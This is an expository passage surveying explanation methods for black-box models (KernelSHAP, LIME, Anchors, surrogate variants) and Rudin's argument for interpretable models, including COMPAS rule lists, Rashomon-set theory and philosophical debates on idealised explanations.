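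KernelSHAP is local in the sense that it explains one prediction, but its weights don't fall steadily with distance from the original input. With ten features, a variation that keeps nine of them gets a weight of 0.1, one that keeps five gets about 0.0014, and one that keeps a single feature gets 0.1 again. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already compared these weights with LIME's and found that the two sets of weights divide nonlinear effects among the features quite differently. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP as one case of a general recipe, in which the analyst chooses a family of simple models, a way of varying the input and a measure of error, and then finds the best fit.

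The requirements don't specify what it means for a feature to be absent. A black box needs a value in every field, so the analyst has to fill in the missing ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the three usual options. The analyst can insert a fixed reference value, such as the average income. The analyst can also average over values from all other applicants, or only from those who match the applicant on the features still present. The last two options agree only if the features are independent of one another.

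Suppose a black box outputs 1 for high earners and 0 for everyone else, and doesn't use the postcode. Half the applicants are high earners, and they all live in one postcode where nobody else lives. For one of these high earners, filling in missing features from all applicants gives income a Shapley value of 0.50 and the postcode zero. Filling them in only from applicants who match on the known features gives each 0.25, because the postcode is enough to infer income. An applicant who suspected postcode discrimination would draw opposite conclusions from the two methods. Lundberg and Lee define their values using the second method, but the approximations that make them practical to compute generally assume that features are independent, which gives the first.

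### What theory shows about LIME

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied how LIME explains a model whose correct explanation is already known, a weighted sum of the features. They used the version of LIME for tables of numbers, which divides each feature's values into bins, by default four with a quarter of the training data in each. A feature counts as "on" in a variation if its value falls into the same bin as in the original input. They assumed that the variations follow a normal distribution.

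In this setting, each of LIME's coefficients is proportional to the target's slope for that feature, and features the target ignores get zero, apart from random noise. With a target of 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight irrelevant features, LIME gave about 11.4 to the first feature, −4.1 to the second and zero to the rest. The features and signs are right, but the coefficients differ almost threefold even though the slopes are equal in size, so Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the magnitudes.

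They then changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, and the second feature disappeared from the explanation. In their formula for a linear target, each coefficient equals the slope multiplied by the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the bin and its weighted average outside. If the two averages are equal, the coefficient is zero however steep the slope is, which is why the feature disappeared.

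For example, suppose incomes have a mean of €25,000 and a standard deviation of €10,000, and an applicant earns €30,000, which falls in the bin from €25,000 to about €31,700. With a wide kernel, incomes inside the bin are higher on average than those outside, so the coefficient has the same sign as the slope. As the kernel narrows, the samples with the most weight cluster around €30,000, and those outside the bin increasingly lie just above it. At a width of about 0.69 standard deviations, the two averages are equal and the coefficient for income is zero. Below that width, the coefficient is negative even if a higher income raises the score.

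Even with unlimited samples and the simplest kind of target, the surrogate's prediction for the original input is generally wrong, because binning discards each value's position within its bin. Garreau and von Luxburg expect such faults to be worse for more complicated models.

Their analysis measured distance between the actual values, whereas the standard software counts how many features have changed bins. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the standard version in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. They proved that its coefficients converge as the number of samples grows, and that it too gives a coefficient of zero to features the model ignores. They also proved that the explanation depends on the input only through its bins, so two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, while a small raise that moves one of them into a different bin can completely change that applicant's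 explanation.

For very wide kernels, the coefficient has a simple form when there are p bins:

coefficient = p/(p − 1) × (average output inside the bin − overall average output)

If the average score is 600 over all samples and 630 over those in the applicant's income bin, the coefficient with four bins is 4/3 × 30 = 40. It compares one quarter of the income scale with the other three, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a small change in income.

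The default settings are closer to this wide extreme than the word "local" suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d) for d features. At that width, a sample that differs from the applicant in every feature still gets a weight of about 0.51, compared with 1 for a sample that matches completely. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give the default as ¾√d, which would make the lowest weight about 0.41. They conclude that the setting isn't truly local.

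Like TREPAN, the standard version also varies each feature separately, so it loses the links between them. When the target isn't linear, some kernel widths can still reduce a coefficient to zero. When the target is a decision tree, Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts in the coefficients that could mislead a reader.

The results for text and images are more reassuring, but they too concern simple models. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that LIME gives meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found the same for linear models and basic shape detectors. It also found that, for smooth image models, LIME's coefficient for a patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients over that patch. Integrated gradients is a separate method that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference image to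 the real one.

### Anchors: a rule in place of a weighted sum

A branch manager who reads that a steady job and a clean record each count for 0.40 can't tell that either one is nearly worthless without the other. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) made a similar objection to LIME, their own earlier method. When LIME explains why a model judged a sentence containing "not bad" to be positive, it gives "not" a positive weight. A reader might wrongly apply that weight to a sentence containing "not good", because the explanation doesn't specify where its weights apply.

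Their alternative is a rule called an anchor. If the rule holds, the black box almost always gives the same answer, whatever the other features are. Two quantities describe a rule A for an input x:

precision(A) = share of variations satisfying A for which the black box gives the same answer as for x

coverage(A) = share of all variations that satisfy A

The method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those with precision of at least τ, a threshold Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. It can only estimate precision from samples, so it requires the rule to meet the threshold with high probability. *MAnchors* (2025) keeps the same definition but speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules.

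Suppose the lender approves scores above 0.5, and all four of the applicant's variations are equally likely. The rule "steady job" has a precision of 50%, because the black box approves one of the two cases that satisfy it. "Steady job and clean record" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%, so that is the anchor. It shows that the features work together, which all three linear fits obscure. But it leaves out the difference between scores of 0.1 and 0.2, since both lead to rejection. For someone who has neither feature, "no steady job" is enough to guarantee rejection, with a coverage of 50%.

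Trying every possible rule would take too long. The basic search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It estimates a range of plausible precisions for each candidate, then runs more queries on the leading ones until one is clearly ahead. It aims for a short rule instead of maximising coverage directly, because short rules tend to cover more cases. *A Sea of Words* (2022) notes that, for text, the default software also looks for the shortest rule whose precision is at least 95%.

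Ribeiro and colleagues found anchors for a model of bad loans on the Lending Club website. One rule was that a FICO score (a standard US credit score) of 649 or less leads to a prediction of a bad loan. Another was that a FICO score between 649 and 699, together with a loan of between $5,400 and $10,000, guarantees a prediction of a good loan. Anchors can also expose faults. A system that answers questions about photographs correctly said that the animal in one picture was a dog. The anchor for that answer was the word "What", and the system also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

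The method estimates an anchor's precision only on the variations it generates. For photographs, it keeps the patches named in the rule and pastes another image over the rest, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the results are quite unrealistic. An anchor with 95% precision on such pictures may be more or less precise on real ones. Inputs near the border between two answers may also need long rules, which cover few other cases.

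### Replacing the straight line

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many variants of LIME meant to improve its fidelity and stability. Some change how LIME draws its samples, and others replace the weighted sum with a more flexible model. Two recent papers measure how much a more flexible model helps.

Shrestha and colleagues change both the sampling and the form of the surrogate. Their method, HF-LIME, samples from a ball around the input, as an earlier variant called LEMON does. It then fits a sum of hinge functions, each zero on one side of a threshold and a sloping line on the other, so the surrogate can bend. In tests on five datasets with three kinds of black box and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's typical error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, which keeps the straight-line fit and changes only the sampling, reduced the error by 47%,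 and the hinges removed about a third of the remaining error.

The comparison with LIME somewhat favors LEMON and HF-LIME, because the test points came from the same kind of ball that those two methods learn from. On a neural network trained on breast cancer data, LIME's typical error was 0.985 at its default width. The outputs are probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have had an error of at most 0.5. HF-LIME scored 0.287 and LEMON 0.228, so LEMON's straight line did better here than HF-LIME's hinges.

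In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) start with an ordinary decision tree fitted around the input. They replace its hard thresholds with gradual ones and adjust them all together to match the black box more closely. The table gives the average R² of three surrogates for neural networks with four hidden layers, along with their stability, which is 1 if repeated runs on the same input give explanations that point in exactly the same direction.

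| Dataset | R², linear | R², ordinary tree | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
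| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The average over the eight datasets rises from 0.51 for the linear surrogate to 0.75 for the neural tree. The gain is very large on California Housing and small on Diabetes, and on Ames Housing the linear surrogate is the best of the three. An analyst can't know beforehand which case applies, but can find out with little effort by fitting both and comparing them on fresh samples. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the slight loss of stability may help, because varied explanations raise the chance of finding a very faithful one, but this does little for an applicant who receives only one explanation.

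Another approach keeps the on/off features and adds terms for combinations of them. In the two-feature example, the formula

g = 0.1 + 0.1z₁ + 0.1z₂ + 0.6z₁z₂

matches the black box exactly in all four cases, and the 0.6 is the part of the score that depends on having both features. The trouble is the number of possible combinations. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words and more than 75 million groups of five.

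*SPEX* (2025) relies on the assumption that only a few combinations of words matter. It was considerably more faithful than LIME on long texts, but it can need about 20,000 queries to explain a single 100-word input. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, observed that when a group of words matters jointly, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns, so ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, records the language model's outputs, fits a large collection of small trees to them, and extracts the most important combinations from the trees. Over four datasets, it matched the models' outputs about 20% more faithfully than weighted sums did, with about a tenth of the queries that SPEX needs. In two of the tasks, about 200 combinations were enough to preserve the match, still far more than the ten words of a typical LIME explanation.

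Butler and colleagues also report that Shapley values did worse than a constant guess on this kind of test, with an R² below zero. A likely reason is that hiding words at random removes about half of them, and KernelSHAP gives such inputs the least weight. Correctly calculated Shapley values can still score low here, because they measure something different from what the test measures.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses combinations of features to estimate Shapley values more accurately. An exact calculation needs 2^d outputs for d features, more than a billion for 30 features, so KernelSHAP fits its weighted sum to a sample of them. PolySHAP instead fits a formula that includes combinations to the sample, then divides each combination's coefficient equally among its features. For the applicant, this gives 0.1 + 0.6/2 = 0.40 for each feature. PolySHAP's estimates were closer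 to the true Shapley values than KernelSHAP's on a range of test problems. Fumagalli and colleagues also proved that a common technique, sampling each set of features together with its complement, makes KernelSHAP return exactly the same estimates as PolySHAP with all pairs included. Either method gives the applicant a score of 0.40 for each feature, without showing that most of it depends on having both.

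## The case for interpretable models instead of explained black boxes

The lender still uses its neural network to decide who gets the loan, however well a surrogate explains the network. Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the lender should replace the network with an interpretable model. The paper circulated in 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2019.

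Rudin's argument rests on two claims: explanations of black boxes are unreliable, and black boxes are usually no more accurate than well-made interpretable models. It needs both because a hospital might accept a flawed explanation in exchange for better diagnoses if black boxes were far more accurate, and there would be little reason to give up a black box that works if explanations were reliable.

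### Why the explanation must be wrong somewhere

Suppose a surrogate is simple enough to read and gives the same output as a lender's black box on every input. The lender could then use the surrogate instead and lose nothing. So if the lender needs the black box, any simple surrogate must differ from it on some inputs, which is why Rudin says explanations "must be wrong".

This reasoning applies to a simple model that claims to cover every input, but not to narrower statements. "With €5,000 less debt you would have qualified" can be exactly true of the black box, and the lender can check it with a single query, but it can't replace the black box because it doesn't decide other applications. Rudin objects to such counterfactuals for a different reason, which is that several usually apply to the same person, and the lender doesn't know which would be easiest for that person to achieve and therefore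 useful. One applicant may find it easier to save money and another to find a better-paid job.

Rudin adds that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a reader who can't tell which tenth has no reason to trust any of them. This is too strong, because the refused applicant knows the lender's decision and can check whether the surrogate's answer matches it. But that check won't reveal a surrogate that gives the same answer as the black box for a different reason. Rudin considers this the more important problem, and the main example is a score used in American courts.

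### COMPAS and race

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a proprietary score that predicts whether someone will be arrested after release. US courts use it widely in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of the inputs. The fitted model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too.

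Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A small example shows how a linear surrogate can go wrong in this way. Suppose a score gives 10 points to anyone under 25 and none to anyone else. One group has two members, aged 20 and 40, and another has two members, aged 30 and 40. The best-fitting sum of an age term and a group term is

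g = 14 − 0.4 × age + 3 × (1 for the first group, 0 for the second)

The real score doesn't use group membership, but the surrogate adds 3 points for it because a straight line in age can't reproduce a step at 25. If scores above 5 count as high risk, the surrogate classifies all four people as the real score does, so its fidelity is 100%. Moving a person from one group to the other would change the surrogate's output but not the real score.

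Because COMPAS is secret, Rudin can say only that it might not use race. Her point about surrogates also does not settle whether COMPAS treats racial groups unequally. A score can treat groups unequally without using race, and researchers can measure this from the scores and outcomes without fitting a surrogate.

Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". The change would matter most to the people who receive these summaries. A defendant who reads "this model predicts you will be arrested because you are black" will take this as a description of how the model works.

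Some explanations are accurate but leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one as evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same. A reader can see from them which part of the image matters, but not how the network uses it.

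### A rule list in place of the score

As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin offers a complete model with three rules and a default:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

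Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS, with similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being filled in wrong, about 73% of COMPAS surveys will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

Anyone can see what the list does and object to it. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. A judge can also see that the list doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for that omission. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't use it either, and many judges may not know this.

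An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced the list by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

This formula resembles the one for designing a surrogate, except that it measures errors against actual outcomes instead of a black box's outputs. CORELS proves that no other list scores better on it than the one it finds, and on the Florida data this took less than a minute.

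Another kind of interpretable model is a scoring system, which adds up a few whole-number points. Rudin presents one that predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds a point for being aged 18 to 24 and subtracts one for being 40 or over, and its other three items concern prior arrests. With no prior arrests, a 20-year-old scores 1, which means a 50.0% risk, and a 45-year-old scores −1, which means an 11.9% risk. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

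Interpretable models don't have to be short. A lender could refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "a short credit history and at least one bad past trade". Nobody would read the whole list, but the lender could show each refused applicant one condition they met, which would be a true and sufficient reason for the refusal. A local surrogate also gives reasons for individual decisions, but they aren't guaranteed to be true or sufficient.

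### Whether complexity buys accuracy

The comparison between COMPAS and the rule list provides little evidence about whether complicated models are more accurate than simple ones. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without a machine learning algorithm, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows only that a secret model was no better than an open one.

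A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is closer to the lender's problem. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin, who took part, reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on this data. Her team's additive model, a sum of one curve per feature, won a special prize.

Rudin's view comes partly from an earlier project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s or earlier. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Performance improved much more when engineers read the simple models, noticed what was wrong with the data and corrected it. In work like this, interpretability can make the final model more accurate.

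Craven and Shavlik's older experiments seem to favor black boxes, since neural networks beat standard decision trees on every task, by up to 13.5 points. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that this kind of comparison doesn't show what small trees can do, because standard tree programs choose one question at a time and never search for the best tree as a whole. Craven and Shavlik's results partly support this. The trees they extracted from the networks were more accurate than the standard ones, so there were better small trees that the standard program had not found. But the extracted trees were still 1.4 to 3.0 points less accurate than the networks.

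Interpretable models also take more work to build. Finding the best small model is computationally hard, and someone who knows the subject has to decide what "interpretable" should mean for it. Companies that charge for each prediction have little reason to publish a three-rule model. Rudin therefore suggests a legal ban on using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

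### The Rashomon set

There is also a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Rudin reasons that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

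Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this precise. For a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, the Rashomon set is

R = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

where L̂(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is a tolerance. If the lender's best model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 past borrowers and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 210. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

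Their first theorem concerns a class of complicated models and a smaller class of simple models within it. It assumes that at least one simple model has a true error within γ of the best complicated model's. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

L̂(best simple model) ≤ L(best complicated model) + γ + b√(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

Here L is the true error over all possible cases, n is the number of training records and b is the largest possible loss on one case. With 10,000 records, b = 1 and ε = 0.05, the last term is about 0.012. If the best complicated model is wrong on 20% of cases and γ is one percentage point, the best simple model will be wrong on at most about 22.2% of the training records. The weakness of this result is that it already assumes a good simple model exists, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this because the true error is unknown.

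They next ask how likely the assumption is to hold if the simple models are a random sample of the complicated ones. If 1% of 100,000 complicated models are good, the chance that none of 459 random draws is good is about 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or 1%. Their own figure is 526 draws, because the theorem also has to allow for an unlucky dataset. Under random sampling, a large Rashomon set makes a good simple model likely. But real simple models are not a random sample, and the paper calls the example artificial.

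Another theorem replaces the random sampling with two other conditions. First, the loss must be smooth, so that moving a model by a distance δ changes its loss by at most Kδ for some constant K. Second, every good complicated model must have a simple model within δ of it. Suppose the best loss is 0.20, the tolerance is 0.02, K is 1 and δ is 0.01. Any complicated model with a loss of at most 0.21 then has a simple neighbour with a loss of at most 0.22, so the neighbour is in the Rashomon set. The larger the set, the more separate simple models it must contain.

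The theorem depends mainly on its second condition, that a simple model exists close to the black box. This condition can fail. For example, if a black box approves applicants whenever income exceeds debt, a ten-leaf tree disagrees with it on 5% of applicants. A good global surrogate needs the same condition to hold. Where the theorem applies, the lender could make its decisions with the simple model and lose little accuracy, so it would have hardly any reason to keep the black box and explain it.

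Semenova and colleagues say most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, but they offer some indirect signs. On all 52 datasets they tried, the best model's training error fell at first as they allowed more complexity, then levelled off while the Rashomon ratio dropped. The bend between these two phases was often a good point to stop adding complexity. An easier check is to run several standard algorithms. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

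### From noisy data to simple models

Rashomon sets seem to be large for many datasets about people. Rudin and colleagues think the reason is noise, meaning that the features don't fully determine the outcome. For example, two borrowers with identical records may fare differently because one loses a job.

Suppose a model has an error of e, and chance then flips each outcome with probability ρ. The model's new error is

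e′ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

If one model is wrong on 10% of cases and another on 14%, flipping a fifth of the outcomes raises their error rates to 26% and 28.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4, so with a tolerance of 3 points the second model now belongs in the Rashomon set. The error rates also become harder to measure, since with 1,000 records the first model's typical sampling error rises from 0.95 to 1.39 percentage points.

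Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain how this leads an analyst towards simple models. They prove that random label flips increase the variance of a model's loss, which loosens their bound on how far the model's true error can exceed its training error. An analyst who tests models on held-back data will notice the growing gap and switch to a simpler class. In their simulations on four datasets, the best decision tree depth fell as they added noise.

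They also argue that a larger share of models are good in a simpler class than in a more complex one. They prove this for full decision trees on yes-or-no features, under three conditions. In every good tree, each leaf must classify clearly more records correctly than incorrectly. Some features must be so uninformative that no tree using only those features would be good. The number of features must be below a limit that depends on the tree's depth (256 for trees with three levels). Calculations on 19 datasets showed the same pattern.

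The Rashomon ratio compares each model with the best one in its own class, so a class of very crude trees can have a high ratio even if all of them predict badly. The evidence that simple models match complicated ones comes instead from the earlier step, where the analyst finds that the simpler class does better on held-back data.

In a further experiment, Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and counted the good four-level trees. On average, the number rose as noise increased. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like this one, not on tight theoretical bounds.

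Rudin made the claim more firmly in an August 2026 interview with Scallan (2026, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*). Rudin said that data on loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are so noisy that "statistically, they can't support that level of complexity", and that when there is noise, simple models will perform as well as complex ones "under very general conditions". The theorems of 2019 and 2023 are more restricted. They make equal accuracy plausible for a noisy table of loan records, but the lender still has to fit both kinds of model and compare them.

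*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that most real tabular datasets seem to have a large Rashomon effect, but that cases with extremely small Rashomon sets are easy to construct.

A large Rashomon set also means that the lender's interpretable model is one choice among many. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) includes a small decision tree that predicts rearrest from age, prior crimes and juvenile record, while the three-rule list uses sex and ignores the juvenile record. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. The chosen model shows the true reason for a decision, but it doesn't show a person who got a bad result, and would have got a good one from the other model, why somebody chose that model.

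### The reply from idealised models

Philosophers of science have questioned whether a surrogate fails as an explanation just because it is wrong somewhere. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) sets out the objection to surrogates as an argument with three premises: a surrogate computes a different function from the black box, it matches the black box imperfectly, and a model with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third.

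The main counterexample is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another, which is false of every real gas. It is also inaccurate at high pressure, but students still learn something true about gases from it. Fleisher thinks LIME can work the same way. LIME represents a neural network as a weighted sum, which is false, but the simplification helps a reader identify the features that made a difference.

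This refutes the claim that any false model is useless as an explanation. But physicists know where the gas law fails, which Fleisher mentions as one reason the law remains useful. A fidelity score of 92% doesn't show where a surrogate fails. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) makes the related point that local surrogates are accurate only for a particular "slice" of the model. An applicant who receives three coefficients usually doesn't know where that slice ends.

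Some defenders of surrogates accept this condition. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* says that approximate explanations keep their value if people remain aware of where and how they depart from the truth. It also argues that interpretable models are in the same position because they are simplifications too. But the two simplify different things. A surrogate simplifies the procedure that made the lender's decision. When the lender uses a rule list, the list is that procedure, so it describes the decision exactly, even though it simplifies the world and its predictions may be wrong as a result.

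A model whose errors are known can still mislead if those errors affect its conclusion. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. The gas law leaves out interactions that barely matter at low pressure and high temperature, which physicists can show by adding correction terms and watching them shrink. The Dutch model, to save computation, assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This assumption put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it.

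Sullivan applies a standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, under which an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. One test is to remove the features an explanation leaves out and see whether the black box still gives the same decision. A surrogate that leaves out the postcode fails if the lender's decision changes when the postcode does. The test wouldn't catch a surrogate that includes race when the black box doesn't use it, because removing the other features would leave the decision unchanged. To catch that error, the analyst also has to check that each feature in the explanation is needed, as Strevens's standard of finding the smallest sufficient set implies.

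Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, risk failing this standard. The reader's knowledge also matters. Physicists know enough to recognise the false assumptions in the gas law, but most people who receive an explanation of a loan decision know little about how machine learning works.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. A surrogate that uses the wrong features may still be good enough for the branch manager's forecast, but an applicant who contests a refusal needs the actual reason. Fleisher agrees. A lender that tells an applicant their income was too low, when it based the decision on something else, has failed to respect their right to an explanation. For this purpose, the idealisation reply works only if somebody has found the surrogate's errors and shown that they don't affect the reason given.

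*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) informally conjectures that a decision function can have useful local explanations for every input only if the function is simple. It also argues that common methods are uninformative unless the analyst can make substantial assumptions about the black box. If the conjecture is right, surrogates can be useful for every input only when the function is so simple that Rudin would consider them unnecessary.

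In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan defends black boxes on different grounds, arguing that a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, not the model's complexity, is what mainly limits a scientist's understanding of the phenomenon. This is a good reason to doubt that an interpretable model automatically explains the world, but it doesn't help the refused applicant, who is asking about the model.

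### Models with no known interpretable form

The other main reply is that some black boxes have no interpretable substitute. Rudin's position has narrowed since 2019, when she and Carlson wrote that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate and interpretable model, "even for deep neural networks".

The evidence for neural networks came from image recognition. Rudin's group built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training images, for example its head with the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The networks use these comparisons to reach the classification, not to explain it afterwards, and Rudin reports that they were about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. But a reader sees only which parts the network treats as similar. The network learns its measure of similarity from data, and that measure is much harder to follow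 than a rule about prior offences.

By 2025, Rudin was distinguishing sharply between noisy and non-noisy problems. Predicting rearrest is noisy because two people with the same record can have different outcomes, whereas a photograph of a chair should always be labeled "chair". Rudin counts vision and language as non-noisy problems, where complex neural networks dominate, and says that the Rashomon effect may not exist there to the same extent. The argument from noise therefore gives no reason to expect that a simple model can match a large language model.

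In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin and Semenova, prefer interpretable models where feasible. But they say that many modern models, including large language models, "lack known interpretable-by-design formulations", and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for understanding them. The word "known" leaves open the possibility that someone will find such formulations later.

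This concession applies only to tasks that need a language model, such as answering questions about a long document. A lender who gives a language model a table of incomes and debts still faces Rudin's original question, because a rule list or an additive model might work equally well. When a task does need a language model, the lack of an alternative doesn't make a post-hoc explanation more accurate. A surrogate can still rely on features that the language model doesn't use, and switching to a rule list isn't an option. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that, in most cases, an explanation must be verifiably consistent with the model it describes. They want researchers to give such foundational questions priority over ad-hoc methods, though they don't ask for a pause in developing new methods.

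## The view that interpretability should be a science

The call to put foundations before ad-hoc methods is part of a wider argument that interpretability should be a science. A lender can run LIME, KernelSHAP or a tree-extraction program on its black-box model and get an explanation from each without stating what it wanted to know. Supporters of this argument want researchers to state the question first, and to say what result would count against an answer.

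### Three levels of question

Karim and colleagues rest their case on a comparison with astrophysics that Hernán, Hsu and Healy had made about data science three months earlier, in nearly the same words. Karim and colleagues don't cite that paper, *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018), which also shows why it matters to start from the question. An earlier hospital stay may help predict which heart patients will die, but nobody would try to save lives by refusing to admit patients. An analyst can use the same records and the same regression to predict deaths or to look for ways of preventing them, but only the second task requires knowledge about causes.

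Karim and colleagues take three levels of question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a lender's applicants from one postcode score 560 on average, and its other applicants average 620.

An associational question is about which things occur together in the observed cases. It concerns p(y | x), the probability of y among cases with x. The 60-point gap is the answer to such a question, because it shows that applicants from the postcode tend to score lower.

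An interventional question is about what happens to y if somebody sets x to a chosen value. It concerns p(y | do(x), z), where z is whatever else the analyst knows about the case. If an analyst changes only the postcode on these applicants' forms and their scores rise by 10 points on average, the other 50 points come from something else, such as lower incomes.

A counterfactual question concerns p(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. For example, suppose an applicant from the postcode scored 595 and needed 600. Would they have reached 600 with a different postcode? The average of 10 points isn't enough to answer this, because the black box may use the postcode only for applicants under 30.

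Karim and colleagues want researchers to write down such questions before training a model. They suggest seven to start with, including which features matter most and how the output would change if a feature took a value that never occurs in the data.

### A pipeline that leaves the model behind

They also outline a pipeline for answering these questions, but they call it hypothetical and did not test it. The analyst first trains an accurate black box and uses a post-hoc method to find the features most strongly linked to its output. The analyst then uses those features and expert knowledge to build a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and keeps only the features that turn out to be causes. Finally, the analyst writes equations for how each variable depends on its causes and uses them to answer counterfactual questions.

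Only the first step is about the black box. The graph and equations describe the world, so they might help show whether moving house makes people more likely to repay, but they can't show why the lender refused somebody.

The refused applicant doesn't need a causal graph to find out how changing an input would affect the score. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that a model's inputs cause its output, however the real-world features are causally related. Anyone who can query the lender's model can therefore change the postcode on the form that scored 595, run the model again and compare the scores.

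Karim and colleagues mix the two kinds of question. They class a model's sensitivity to a feature as associational, although methods such as LIME measure it by changing the input, which is an intervention on the model. Their question about forcing a feature to an unobserved value seems to be about the model, but they answer it in the pipeline with a graph of the world.

Their hopes for drug design and bioinformatics suggest they mainly want to learn about the world. For that purpose the first step is risky, because it can discard a cause before the causal analysis begins. Suppose a lender gives debt counselling to the 100 borrowers its staff worry about most, and this raises their repayment rate from 60% to 80%. Another 100 borrowers get no counselling and also repay at a rate of 80%. Counselling is then uncorrelated with repayment, and if the staff's worries aren't in the data, the black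 box would probably make little use of it. The pipeline would then drop counselling at the first step, even though it raises repayment.

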